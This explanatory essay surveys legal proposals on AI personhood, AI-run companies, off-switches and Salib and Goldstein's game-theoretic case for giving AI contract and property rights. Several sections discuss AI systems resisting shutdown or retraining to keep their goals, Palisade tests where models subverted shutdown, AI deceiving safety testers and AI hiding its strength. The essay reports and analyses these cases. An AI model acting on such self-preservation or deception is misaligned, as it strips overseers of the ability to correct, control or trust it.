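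If they are right, a court could freeze the orphaned AI's account and switch it off without giving it any rights. The law also already covers the owner's death, since the property of someone who dies without heirs generally goes to the state. The law has more trouble when people want to keep dealing with the AI, because they need a party that can make binding promises and own the money needed to fulfill them. The functional argument for personhood therefore fits an ownerless AI that people find useful better than one they only want to stop.

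Leibo and colleagues also consider what people might owe to a machine. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, because the local Māori regard it as an ancestor and the status helped to reconcile their law with the state's. A family might feel similarly about an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, and want to protect it from deletion whether or not it could feel pain. Such a right would be based on the family's attachment to the AI, just as a rule against shooting Ben's dog is based on Ben's attachment to the dog. The right would also be easy to abuse. Leibo and colleagues warn that companies profit from designing AI systems that seem vulnerable or affectionate, and they would attach rules against manipulation to any such protection.

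### Companies run by software

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) starts from "responsibility gaps", harms that nobody can fairly trace to a particular human. One example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and sent American share prices plunging for several minutes. Brensing doubts that naming a responsible human will help once systems pursue goals on their own, because that human's responsibility will become a formality.

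Brensing's solution uses ordinary company law. Humans would control a holding company that owned several operating companies, each with a stated purpose. An AI would act through an operating company that had its own assets and answered to the courts. This proposal falls between the positions of two American law professors. Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that software could in theory run a limited liability company, because the statutes do not explicitly require a human. Lynn LoPucki replied in 2017 that such companies would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes, and wanted to close the gap in the law that allowed them.

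The proposal includes no claim about consciousness. Brensing treats moral status and legal agency as independent, since an animal may have moral status without being able to sue, while a company can sue but has no moral status. The state could withdraw legal agency if the experiment went badly. A trial with limited companies in the European Union is in preparation.

Brensing places ultimate human liability with the holding company, but its shareholders normally have limited liability too. Unless lawmakers require insurance or make the owners personally liable, victims can recover only what the two companies own. The structure also helps only with AI systems whose makers agree to use it, so it does not cover orphaned systems whose origins are hidden.

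Lawmakers in the US state of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, are expected to consider a draft bill in January 2027 that would create companies run by an AI agent, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. Each company would have one member, a person or an organisation, who must keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for its debts only after failing to fund it or using it for crime or fraud. The company could own assets, sue and do any lawful business except banking. Arab48's *ولاية ديلاوير الأميركيّة تدرس الاعتراف بشركات يديرها الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) adds that the authorities could suspend the company, cancel its status or ask a court to dissolve it. The scheme would run as a 30-month trial.

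Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, says the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worries about "outsourcing liability", which is close to what Bryson and her co-authors predicted. The member's own money is at risk only if the company is inadequately funded, so much depends on how much funding counts as adequate.

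### Persons made by law and persons recognised by law

Alexander, Simon and Pinard think that company-style personhood will not last as a solution for the most advanced systems. They distinguish fictional persons, whom the law creates, from natural persons, whom it recognises. A state can create and abolish a company, but when it registers a baby's birth, it gives her a "legal identity", the official recognition of someone who already exists and has rights such as life and freedom from slavery.

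Alexander and colleagues argue from coherence, the idea that the parts of the law should fit together. Courts can treat today's AI systems as objects, much as they treat cars and dogs, by tracing any harm back to a person. This may become harder with future robots. People may want to marry a robot companion, leave it an inheritance or set it free, and nobody can do these things with an object. If one country allows them and another does not, their courts will reach conflicting decisions. Treating robots as fictional persons, as the law treats companies, would solve some of these problems but create others, and a company cannot marry either. Alexander and colleagues tentatively conclude that legal identity may fit best for at least some advanced and clearly individual systems.

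Unusually, they recommend legal identity, a status-based idea, partly because of what it would do for the legal system. The same reasoning would support any alternative that worked better. For example, if few people ever wanted to marry a robot, lawmakers could keep the law coherent much more easily by refusing to let them.

### The rights monster

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, reject both kinds of personhood for AI. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI. Against natural personhood, they argue that human rights rest on a particular kind of consciousness, a single stream of experience that lasts over time and can be pleasant or painful. They think present neural networks probably have no consciousness because of how the networks are built, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind, since one system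 may run as many copies at once, with no lasting individual to hold the rights.

In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) summarizes the paper's functional objection to company-style personhood. He says that the purpose of rights is freedom from control, so giving rights to AI systems means losing control of them. If AI systems could vote, for instance, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters. Almost any right would help some of them campaign for more, and unlike companies, they can argue for themselves. Running companies would give AI systems a shortcut to rights, because companies have gained many person-like rights over the centuries. In the United States, companies may spend money to influence elections, so an AI in charge of one could do so too.

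Leibo and colleagues would answer the example of voting by leaving the vote out of the bundle. This addresses what lawmakers grant initially, but Hoel and Aguirre are worried about what follows, and the history of companies gives them some support. Lawmakers granted companies legal personality so that they could hold property and trade, and American judges later gave them rights of political speech, which state legislatures could not take back because they come from the federal constitution. But whether machines would gain further rights in the same way depends on politics. Companies had rich and influential owners to press their case for more than a century, and it is unclear how often humans would do the same for a machine that competes with them.

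Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also treats consciousness as central. In Mint's *Humanity's choices on AI today will shape the future*, he says the law rests on an inner life because it tests for motive and intention. That is true of much criminal law, but courts hold companies to their contracts without supposing a company feels anything. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an AI that carries out a dead man's will. His heirs need it to be faithful to his wishes, hard to manipulate and good with money, and it could be all of these without being conscious. Some philosophers also doubt that moral standing requires consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several, including Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that leading theories of well-being imply that some AI systems could have well-being without being conscious.

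Hoel and Aguirre recommend keeping all AI systems under human control, listing them on a public register, and making the reasons for their decisions readable by courts. They also want developers to build "qualiaphobic" AI, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that people can deny it rights with a clear conscience. *Anima, Bicameral*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds three sketchy plans for this in Hoel's work and serious obstacles to each. One plan is to remove the parts of a network that resemble consciousness, but the network may need those parts to reason. Even complete success would answer only the status-based case for personhood, because a system with no feelings could still run up debts, injure people or resist its makers, and these are the problems that functional arguments are supposed to solve.

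### Switching off a person

Several opponents of AI rights fear that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that the law would allow a shutdown. They see little difficulty for AIs with company-style personhood, since a state can dissolve any company it has created. But dissolving a company ends only its legal rights, and the software would keep running until somebody cut off its servers.

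The harder case is an AI that the law recognised as a natural person. Alexander and Simon assume that it would have a right to go on existing, much like a human right to life. They distinguish a kill-switch, which deletes the system, from an off-switch, which pauses it and saves its weights (the numbers set by training) and current state. A pause restricts the AI's liberty but does not end its existence. Governments already restrict human liberty for public safety through quarantine, pre-trial detention and compulsory psychiatric care, as long as they follow a fair procedure. A paused AI may lose less than a human detainee, because the detainee ages while confined.

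On this view, a court would weigh the AI's liberty against people's right to protection from serious harm, and would usually decide in favour of protection. Regular safety reviews would determine when the AI could run again. Alexander and Simon also think that rights might make the off switch easier to use, because an AI that expects fair treatment has less reason to resist. Suleyman cites tests by Palisade Research in which some models subverted a shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time. Those models had no rights, so withholding rights does not guarantee obedience, but the tests cannot show that granting rights would help. An AI would have reason to accept a pause only if it expected to be switched on again, and a government that left paused systems in storage for decades would soon destroy that expectation.

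Alexander and Simon do not propose rights for any existing system, and they would prefer strict conditions. A candidate might need reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity, sentience, a firm disposition to act morally and the ability to keep promises. They say that systems nobody can align probably would not qualify, so no right would prevent people from switching those systems off. This makes their proposal safer but less useful, because misaligned systems are the ones people would most want to persuade to accept an off-switch, and they would get nothing in return.

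Their argument therefore addresses the fear that nobody would be legally allowed to stop an AI, but not the fear that nobody would want to. An AI that ran a profitable company and gave money to politicians might break no law and threaten no lives, so a court would have no grounds to pause it.

### States that refuse

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for machines. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded much the same things from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising the personhood of AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather, among other things. All three laws are in force, and Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with explicit bans in 2026. The lists suggest that lawmakers were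 thinking of cases like the Whanganui River at least as much as of machines.

Lawmakers in Ohio, Missouri, Oklahoma and Kentucky have taken up similar measures. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 went well beyond Idaho's law. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers, and hold humans responsible for harm the systems cause. Missouri's proposed "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" contains much the same rules.

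Such a law has a status-based reason, that machines are not sentient, and a functional one, to stop people from avoiding responsibility by blaming their software. The sponsors could drop the claim about sentience and keep the rest, as Bryson and her co-authors did.

The laws would affect companies like those Delaware is considering differently. Under Delaware's draft, the legal person would be the company, not the AI that runs it, so a ban on AI personhood might not apply. Ohio's bill went further by also barring AI systems from company office. But a ban on machine property can hurt victims when the AI's owner is dead or hidden, because they need a fund that a court can seize, and the AI's earnings may be the only one. If the owner is known and can pay, victims lose nothing from the ban, since they can sue the owner.

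## Contract rights as a way out of conflict between humans and AI (2024–2026)

Ohio's bill would stop AI systems from owning property. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that AI systems already have no legal rights, and that this makes violent conflict between humans and machines more likely. They released a draft in August 2024 and published the final article in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2026. Their case for giving AI systems the private law rights of a company rests on human safety, so it depends on how an AI behaves, not on whether it is conscious.

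### Outside the law's protection

Salib and Goldstein call AI's present position a state of nature. Governments and courts exist, but they protect only the AI's owner. A company may copy, retrain or delete its AI as it likes, and the police would help the company against anyone who interfered.

Companies have good reason to use these powers. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI cannot pursue its other goals in its spare time or pay for them itself, because the owner is entitled to all its time and earnings. So the owner will want to replace or retrain it. The AI will want to prevent this, since it cannot achieve its goals once it is switched off or given new ones. If it resists, the state will take the owner's side, which gives the AI a reason to disable the state too. The owner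 benefits from replacing the AI, but other people bear most of the danger.

The argument covers AI systems with three features:

- Their goals conflict at least partly with human goals. (A "goal" here is just a result that the system's behaviour tends to bring about.)
- They can predict what others will do and plan around it.
- They are moderately powerful, which means they have some chance of defeating human control but would run a real risk by trying.

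Humans can switch off weaker systems and might pose no threat to much stronger ones. Salib and Goldstein add that a similar conflict could arise without misalignment, if two hostile groups each built an AI that faithfully served its builders.

### The first matrix

In the model, humans and AI can each attack the other or ignore it. Human attacks include shutting the AI down, retraining it and controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that keeps humans from pursuing their goals. Each side would try to disable the other permanently, because a limited attack invites reprisals. For example, an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid being shut down would soon have to fight everyone else.

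The table shows the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the raids on the two orchards. Both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it follows from four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the resources the other side would have used, fighting destroys some of those resources, attacking is better than being attacked, and two attacks destroy more than one. If mutual attack were worse for each side than giving in, the game would resemble the Hawk-Dove game, and one side might back down. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

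### Why a right not to be deleted is not enough

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects humans to destroy it if they can. A basic negative right offers it something better. The law could forbid humans to delete the AI, switch it off unnecessarily or change its goals, but they could still make it work for them nearly all the time, which Salib and Goldstein call exploiting it. For example, a company that could not delete an old model might give almost all its computers to the new one.

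They represent such a right as a transfer of 1,500 from humans to the AI when humans exploit it and it obeys.

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans still do better by exploiting the AI, whatever it does. If they do, the AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so the only equilibrium is for humans to exploit and the AI to obey. This avoids a war, but only as long as humans keep exploiting the AI. If they grew kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

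A small change in the figures removes this equilibrium. The transfer must be more than 1,000, or the AI would rather attack. It must also leave humans with more than 3,000, or they would rather ignore the AI. Both conditions can hold only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000. If it is worth 3,999, the first matrix is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer meets both conditions. Salib and Goldstein conclude that in that case basic negative rights could not make humans safe.

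This conclusion is too strong if the two sides can choose at random, which their article does not work through. If the law transfers 1,001, leaving humans with 2,998, then in equilibrium humans exploit the AI 99.9 per cent of the time and the AI obeys 99.8 per cent of the time. The risk of attack is far lower than in the first matrix, though not zero.

The other objection, that the AI may not believe humans will keep their word, is more serious. Humans lose whatever the AI gains from a negative right, so the more generous the right, the more they gain by withdrawing it. An AI that expects them to withdraw it has a reason to attack first. The problem gets worse if the AI is growing stronger, because humans may prefer to fight while they can still win. Thucydides explained Sparta's war against Athens in a similar way.

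Salib and Goldstein think that even people who care mainly about the welfare of AI should take the case for contract rights seriously. They doubt that anyone can reliably tell which systems count morally, and they cite factory farms as evidence that people seldom grant rights out of kindness when those rights require sacrifice. A right that also benefits humans would be more likely to last. If it let the AI choose its own goals, humans would not have to know what was good for it.

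### Breaking one large bargain into many small ones

Contracts can benefit both sides. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 6 and pays 3 for them, so the buyer and seller each end up with 3. Without an enforceable contract, each is tempted to take what the other provides and give nothing in return. The table shows the payoffs that Salib and Goldstein give for this trade, with the buyer's first.

| Who performs | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
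|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Only the seller | 5 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Only the buyer | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Neither | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Without a contract, this is another prisoner's dilemma, and no trade takes place. A contract lets the injured party sue for what was promised, though both parties pay some legal costs. Each party then does better by keeping its promise, whatever the other does.

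Nobody could enforce a contract between humans and AI not to attack each other. If the AI broke it and won, there might be no courts left, or no people to bring a claim. If humans broke it, they would have destroyed the AI that could bring one. An ordinary contract does not have this problem. Almost any goal an AI might have requires computing power, and humans own the computers, so humans might offer an AI computing time in return for a vaccine. If they took the vaccine and withheld the computing time, the courts would still be there to order them to provide it.

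The two sides can also make such bargains again and again, whereas an attack ends their dealings for good. At 3 per round, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 rounds, slightly more than it could get from a one-sided attack. The first matrix then becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

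Trade can keep creating new wealth, which gives humans their own reason to respect the AI's rights. Salib and Goldstein cite research linking trade to peace, including Jha's studies of Indian towns and Israeli voters. The argument requires that humans continue to have something worth selling to AIs.

### What a contract needs behind it

An AI gains nothing from a contract if somebody can take its payment away, so it also needs property rights. It needs the right to sue for harm as well, because anyone who could destroy it without penalty could dictate terms by threatening to do so.

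Salib and Goldstein illustrate the danger with the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of the merchants it convicted and used the money to find more victims. Lenders could not recover their money from imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. One group's insecurity thus made trade riskier for everyone else. Salib and Goldstein consider the right to sue for deliberate harm essential, but they are less sure about the right to sue for accidents, which a very capable AI might easily avoid.

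Together, these rights would give an AI much of the protection that a negative right offers. They would also end the present business model, because a company could no longer claim all of an AI's time or delete it for dealing with somebody else. Salib accepted this in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a June 2025 podcast interview, when Daniel Filan asked how companies would make money. Salib suggested that the AI might owe its maker 15 or 20 per cent of its revenue until investors had received a fixed maximum return. He conceded that any such charge would make trade less attractive compared with war.

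*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that an AI should have inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist. This would make the AI more secure but leave a court less to seize if the AI injured someone. *Against Coercion* also argues that AI systems would benefit from legal protection against one another, a motive that a model with only one AI player leaves out.

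Salib and Goldstein make no firm prediction about whether voting rights would help. Foreign companies and immigrants can often own property and make contracts without a vote, and governments seldom tax them so heavily that those rights become worthless. Three other rights would probably make humans less safe. An AI with a right to improve itself could quickly upset the balance of power, and one with a right to reproduce could soon outnumber humans. A right to privacy would let an AI hide its strength, and wars are more likely when two sides disagree about who would win.

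### How sure each side has to be

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium in the final matrix. If the AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the new rights have therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. They do not calculate how confident each side must be that the other will trade before it is willing to trade itself, but their figures are sufficient to do so.

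Let *X* be the value of lasting peace to each side, and *p* the chance that the other side will trade. On average, trading is worth *pX* and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), or 1,000 + 4,000*p*. Trading is therefore better only if *p* is greater than 1,000/(*X* − 4,000).

| Value of lasting peace (*X*) | Rounds of trade | *p* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1,667 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
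| 9,000 | 3,000 | 20% |
| 24,000 | 8,000 | 5% |

After 1,667 rounds, peace is possible but very fragile, because a doubt of one in a thousand is enough to make attacking the better choice. Salib and Goldstein say that the standard tests for choosing between equilibria favour trade because its payoffs are so much higher. One of these tests, risk dominance, favours whichever choice is better if the other side is equally likely to do either. Trade passes this test only when *X* is above 6,000.

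They also give a three-round example in an appendix, where each round of trade is worth 4, a one-sided attack 10 and mutual attack 2. They call cooperation risk-dominant here, but trading and attacking are both worth 6 against an opponent equally likely to do either, so the two choices are tied.

### How long trade has to last

Salib and Goldstein treat a gain in the distant future as worth the same as one today. They say in a footnote that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more rounds were needed, but if the discount is too large, no number of rounds is enough. If each side values every round at 0.999 times the one before, the total value of trade at 3 per round cannot exceed 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000. Trade can be worth more than 5,000 only if each side values every round at more than 0.9994 times the one before.

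This condition is harder to meet when rounds are longer. If the two sides trade every day, each could value a gain a year away at about 20 per cent less than one today and still prefer peace. If they trade once a year, the discount has to be less than 0.06 per cent a year, and few traders would discount the future so little. A chance that trade will stop has the same effect as a discount, so an AI that expects a newer model to take its customers soon has less to lose from war.

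The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how much it has already earned. In the three-round example, each side has 8 after two rounds of trade. An attacker in the last round would end up with 10, less than the 12 it would have if it kept trading. But if it could keep its 8 and add 10, it would have 18, so it would attack. The other side would foresee this and attack in the second round, and by the same reasoning both would attack in the first. War might destroy most of what the attacker had earned, but some kinds of gain are harder to lose. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers, and it could keep the ones it had already found.

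If past gains are safe, peace depends on neither side knowing when trade will end. Salib and Goldstein say in another footnote that cooperation requires an indefinite number of rounds, although their appendix obtains cooperation in three. When Filan asked about this, Salib agreed that if both sides could foresee a war soon, they would start it now. But he thought people and countries usually behave as if they could deal with each other indefinitely. The United States, for instance, could seize Guatemala's natural resources but prefers to buy its coffee. Filan also worried that trade would make the AI better at fighting, and Salib said he should be "medium worried".

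### Law as a focal point

Some scholars would doubt that changing the law can affect conflict between humans and AI. One school of international relations holds that states obey international law only when it suits them. Ellickson found that ranchers in Shasta County mostly ignored the law and got on well without it. If humans and AI stand to gain so much from trade, perhaps they will trade regardless of the law.

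Salib and Goldstein reply that each human decision-maker still has to work within the law. A judge who saw the wisdom of enforcing an AI's contract would be unlikely to do so if the AI was property under the statute. A company would not give its obsolete models bank accounts unless it had to.

Filan suggested that reputation might be enough to make people keep their agreements, since they rarely sue over small purchases. Salib agreed that reputation is a large part of why people keep their agreements in ordinary trade, but said it works best among people who deal with one another repeatedly. It also builds on legal rights that an AI lacks. If an AI earned digital coins today, its owner could take them without breaking any law.

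Even if the law could not change the payoffs, it could help the two sides settle on trade instead of war. By granting rights publicly, humans would show the AI that they expected to gain from peace and intended to keep it, which would create what Friedman calls a focal point. Salib and Goldstein think the grant would be most convincing if it came early, while humans could still dominate the AI and take everything it produced. The AI would have more reason to believe them then, because they would be giving up something valuable by choice.

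Alexander and colleagues likewise suggest that a stable legal status could give advanced AI a reason to cooperate. In their companion work on the off-switch, Alexander and Simon treat such strategic reasons as among the main ones for recognising sufficiently person-like systems as natural persons. A government would probably find it harder to withdraw that status than to withdraw a company's rights. This would make the commitment more credible to the AI, but also harder to reverse if it proved a mistake.

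### Which system holds the rights

The model treats all AI systems as one player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic at first, because even millions of copies of one system would act as a single decision-maker if they shared goals and could coordinate. Contract law still requires a way to identify who made each promise and who has to keep it.

Filan suggested that the owner could be the weights alone, the weights together with the software that lets the model act, or even each separate conversation, so that every new chat would create another owner. Salib did not think there was necessarily a natural answer. He would choose whichever unit made the system cheapest to run, considering how easily people could track the unit and how far its parts shared the same goals. Filan added that the parts should be able to communicate, or one might make promises that another knew nothing about.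 The law already lets groups of people with different aims own property together, as companies do.

What counts as a single owner affects whether the argument for peace works. An owner that existed for only one conversation would have no long future of trade to protect. If all the copies counted as one owner, it would have much more to lose, but if one copy committed fraud, the others could lose everything they had earned.

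*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a case in which investigators must decide whether they are dealing with 18 separate agents, each with its own tasks and memory, or one agent acting through all of them. It calls this a question of "thick" identity. "Thin" identity means connecting an AI's actions to the humans behind it. A court needs only thin identity to make a human owner pay, but it must settle the question of thick identity before it can fine the AI itself.

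Retraining causes a related problem, because the many small weight changes that improve a model can also change its goals. An AI that gained rights partway through training might refuse to continue. Salib told Filan that he had not thought much about this before, and that it could limit how capable AI became through training. The developer might avoid this limit by releasing one version and training a copy of it. The released AI would keep its goals, but it might still object, because the improved copy could take its work.

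Safety tests could also bring back the original threat, because an AI that would be retrained or switched off for failing has a reason to deceive its testers. Salib suggested that test results could instead determine which legal duties the AI would have after release. He accepted that this would not be enough for an AI that valued human suffering above everything else, because humans could not safely trade with it.

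### Duties and timing

An AI that owns property has something to lose, so courts can punish it in proportion to what it did. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to stop AIs from becoming too powerful. They suggest banning an AI from improving itself without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. It might also have to report how it used its computing power and give regulators a copy of its weights. The penalty for a breach should depend on how much the breach helped the AI escape control, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

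Duties reduce the risk from an AI that obeys them, but they also make peace less valuable to it. Suppose peace is worth 6,000 to the AI without duties and 5,500 with them. To choose peace, the AI then has to be 67 per cent confident that humans will keep it, instead of 50 per cent. Salib told Filan something similar about monitoring, which could help enforce the law. But a company that used monitoring to make the AI do only what the company wanted would be attacking the AI, in the model's terms.

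Salib thinks an AI that acts independently should bear much of the liability for the harm it does. Its maker could still be liable for careless training. If the AI could not pay at once, a court could make it pay from its future earnings instead of letting it go bankrupt. Some harm would be hard to detect. Filan gave the example of a vaccine that seems to work but kills people five years later. Salib replied that the time limit for suing often starts only when the victim could reasonably have discovered the harm.

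Salib and Goldstein would grant these rights before AI becomes moderately powerful. Since nobody will know exactly when AI is about to reach that point, they think it is better to act too early than too late. They would still wait until a system could use its rights sensibly. The law lets children cancel most contracts because they might agree to foolish ones, and AI systems might do the same. Customers have already talked chatbots into unauthorised discounts.

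Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could probably take the rights back. If an AI tried to seize power and failed, people would quickly unite against AI, and its rights would be unlikely to stop them. But a peaceful AI would then have reason to doubt that its own rights are secure, because humans might withdraw them after an attack by a different system.

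## The efficiency case for letting AI systems earn and own (2025–2026)

AI systems already buy and sell, but always on someone else's behalf. If Ben tells an AI agent to order crates for his apples, it pays from his account, and the supplier's contract is with him. No AI system is yet a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, so lawyers trace an AI system's actions back to a legal person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes that AI can take part in commerce without personhood.

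Salib and Goldstein first argued for AI rights as a way to avoid war. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they argue that AI would also produce far more for humans if it could trade on its own account. Their argument concerns "AGIs", which they define as systems with human-level intelligence, a human-level ability to plan and pursue goals, and some goals that humans do not share. They would give these systems the same private law rights they proposed in their first argument.

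### Serfs and planners

Salib and Goldstein compare an economy of owned AIs with slavery and serfdom, which often made owners rich but everyone else poorer. Unfree workers had little reason to work hard or invent anything, because their owners took the results. They also could not move to jobs where they would have been most useful. The law had little influence over people who could neither make contracts nor own anything.

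The best historical evidence comes from Russia. The economists Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that abolishing serfdom there raised industrial output by 39 to 86 per cent and total output by nearly 18 per cent. Salib and Goldstein also cite two weaker cases, East Germany and the Soviet Union. East Germany's energy workers were less than half as productive as West Germany's, but they earned wages, so the gap reflects central planning more than unpaid labour. In the Soviet Union, the 3 per cent of sown land left in private hands grew 40 to 60 per cent of the food. But families could put far more work into each acre of a private plot than the collective farms did, so comparing output by land area exaggerates the advantage of private farming.

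### Does a machine need a reason to work?

A serf holds back because work tires him and he would rather do something else. An AI does not get tired, and its willingness to work comes from training. *How to Count AIs*, by Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel, describes how developers give a model problems with checkable answers and reward it for correct ones. According to the paper, models trained this way seem to become both able and inclined to pursue objectives. The "reward" is a number that the training program uses to adjust the model's weights, and the model cannot spend it. Such systems already plan live events and write software without pay.

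Salib and Goldstein's case for wages therefore depends on misalignment. An AI with its own goals may do its owner's work badly while the owner keeps all the proceeds, and do it better if it can spend some of them on those goals. But a wage does not fix every kind of bad work. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their negative feelings. OpenAI blamed the weight that training had given to signals such as user feedback. The remedy was different training, since the model was not withholding effort for lack of pay.

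Even where a wage improves an AI's work, humans may not gain. Suppose an unpaid AI produces 90 units, and would produce 100 if it could keep a fifth of its output. Total output rises by 10, but humans get 80 instead of 90. If the unpaid AI produces only 60, humans gain 20 by paying it. The case for wages thus depends on how much unpaid AIs hold back, and evidence from serfs is a poor guide to that.

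An owner who would gain by paying an AI could offer to pay it without any change in the law. But the AI might not believe the offer, because the owner could take the money back. The strongest reason for a legal right to wages is that it would let owners make binding promises to pay.

Owners could instead watch AIs and punish them, but Salib and Goldstein think this would be harder and more expensive than it was with human workers. Unlike landlords, however, an owner can read the AI's records, retrain it, or give the same job to ten copies and compare the results. Comparing copies would expose carelessness, but it might miss deliberate shirking if all ten had the same reason to shirk.

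### Sending the work where it is worth most

Free workers tend to move to better-paid jobs, which are usually the more valuable ones. Salib and Goldstein worry that an owned AI with the talent of an Einstein might spend its time answering customers' questions because nobody knew where else to use it. But a human Einstein can do only one job at a time, while a company can run copies of a model in a call centre and a laboratory at once. The copies compete for computing power, which already has a market price.

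A company may still keep its AI away from valuable work that would help a competitor. Salib and Goldstein doubt that OpenAI would let its best models do research for Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic would pay 10 for that research, OpenAI would lose 12 in sales, and customers would gain 7 from better products. OpenAI would refuse, even though the work would produce a net gain of 5. The bargaining Coase described would not solve this, because millions of customers cannot easily organize to pay OpenAI. An AI that could choose its own employer would take the 10. But because it would ignore OpenAI's loss, it would also take the job if customers gained nothing, which would produce a net loss of 2.

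Salib also defends rights for perfectly aligned AI systems. In his interview with Filan, he said that an AI that wanted only to help humanity would still have to work out what people needed most, and that prices are the main tool for this. The argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices combine knowledge that no central planner could collect. It shows that AIs should see prices and act on them, but they can do this without keeping the money, just as a shop manager can respond to prices without owning any of the shop.

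Lawmakers could therefore let AIs run firms that humans own. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* argues that an AI would create more value as a manager with legal personality than as a tool. American law requires the managers of corporations to be human but lets legal persons manage other kinds of firm. The article would limit AI managers to private firms that are not corporations. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. The company would hold money and sign contracts, and a digital key would prove that each action was the company's. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. This would achieve much of what Salib and Goldstein want from free movement and prices, while people kept the profits.

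### Who would pay to build one?

An AI that owns its earnings is a poor investment for its maker. Filan suggested to Salib that the proposal might work as a pause on AI development, because nobody would spend a fortune training a system that could leave. Salib agreed that if Congress simply granted the rights, companies would probably stop building AIs that qualified, or move abroad. They might also make systems less able to act independently. Salib's alternative was to give the maker 15 or 20 per cent of the AI's revenue, up to a cap that might be as high as a hundred times the investment.

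The size of that share matters more than the cap. Suppose a model costs 600 to train and earns 400 a year, after running costs, for two years before its customers switch to a newer model. An owner who keeps all the earnings makes a profit of 200. A maker with a fifth of them gets 160 and loses 440. It would need three quarters to break even, and an AI that had to hand over that much would have less reason to work hard. Investors could accept a smaller share only if they expected models to earn far more or last far longer.

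Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, turns the investment problem into an argument for AI rights. If AIs could demand wages, a company would recover its training costs only by building AIs that chose to pay it back. Only an aligned AI would choose this, he argues, so the right to wages would strengthen the commercial incentive to solve alignment. Salib and Goldstein take the degree of misalignment as given, whereas Assadi expects the law to change it. (His main argument is about why AIs would respect human property.)

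Companies already have a commercial reason to want obedient AIs, since an obedient AI does more of what its owner wants. A right to wages would strengthen that reason, because the owner could no longer take the money from an unwilling AI. It would also give companies a clear test of obedience, which is whether the AI's payments to them arrived.

But an AI's willingness to pay its maker is a narrow kind of alignment. A company could profit from an AI that handed over all its earnings and cheated everyone else. An AI might also repay its maker reliably while it was small and closely watched, then stop once it had enough money to support itself.

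Assadi's proposal also fits poorly with Salib and Goldstein's. If the law guarantees the maker a fifth of the revenue whether or not the AI is willing, the maker has less reason to train for willingness. And an AI that is glad to give away everything it earns does not need wages to make it work, so the more successful Assadi's AIs were, the less the comparison with serfs would apply to them.

### How much is left for humans

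Salib and Goldstein accept that whatever AIs consume leaves less for humans, but they expect faster growth to make up for it. If AIs end up consuming half of all resources, humans are still better off if the economy is more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been.

If the economy grows by 5 per cent a year with AI rights and 4 per cent without them, and AIs take half of output from the start, humans are worse off than they would be without AI rights for about 72 years. If it grows by 10 per cent with rights, humans catch up in about 12 years. If the AIs' share keeps rising, humans may never catch up.

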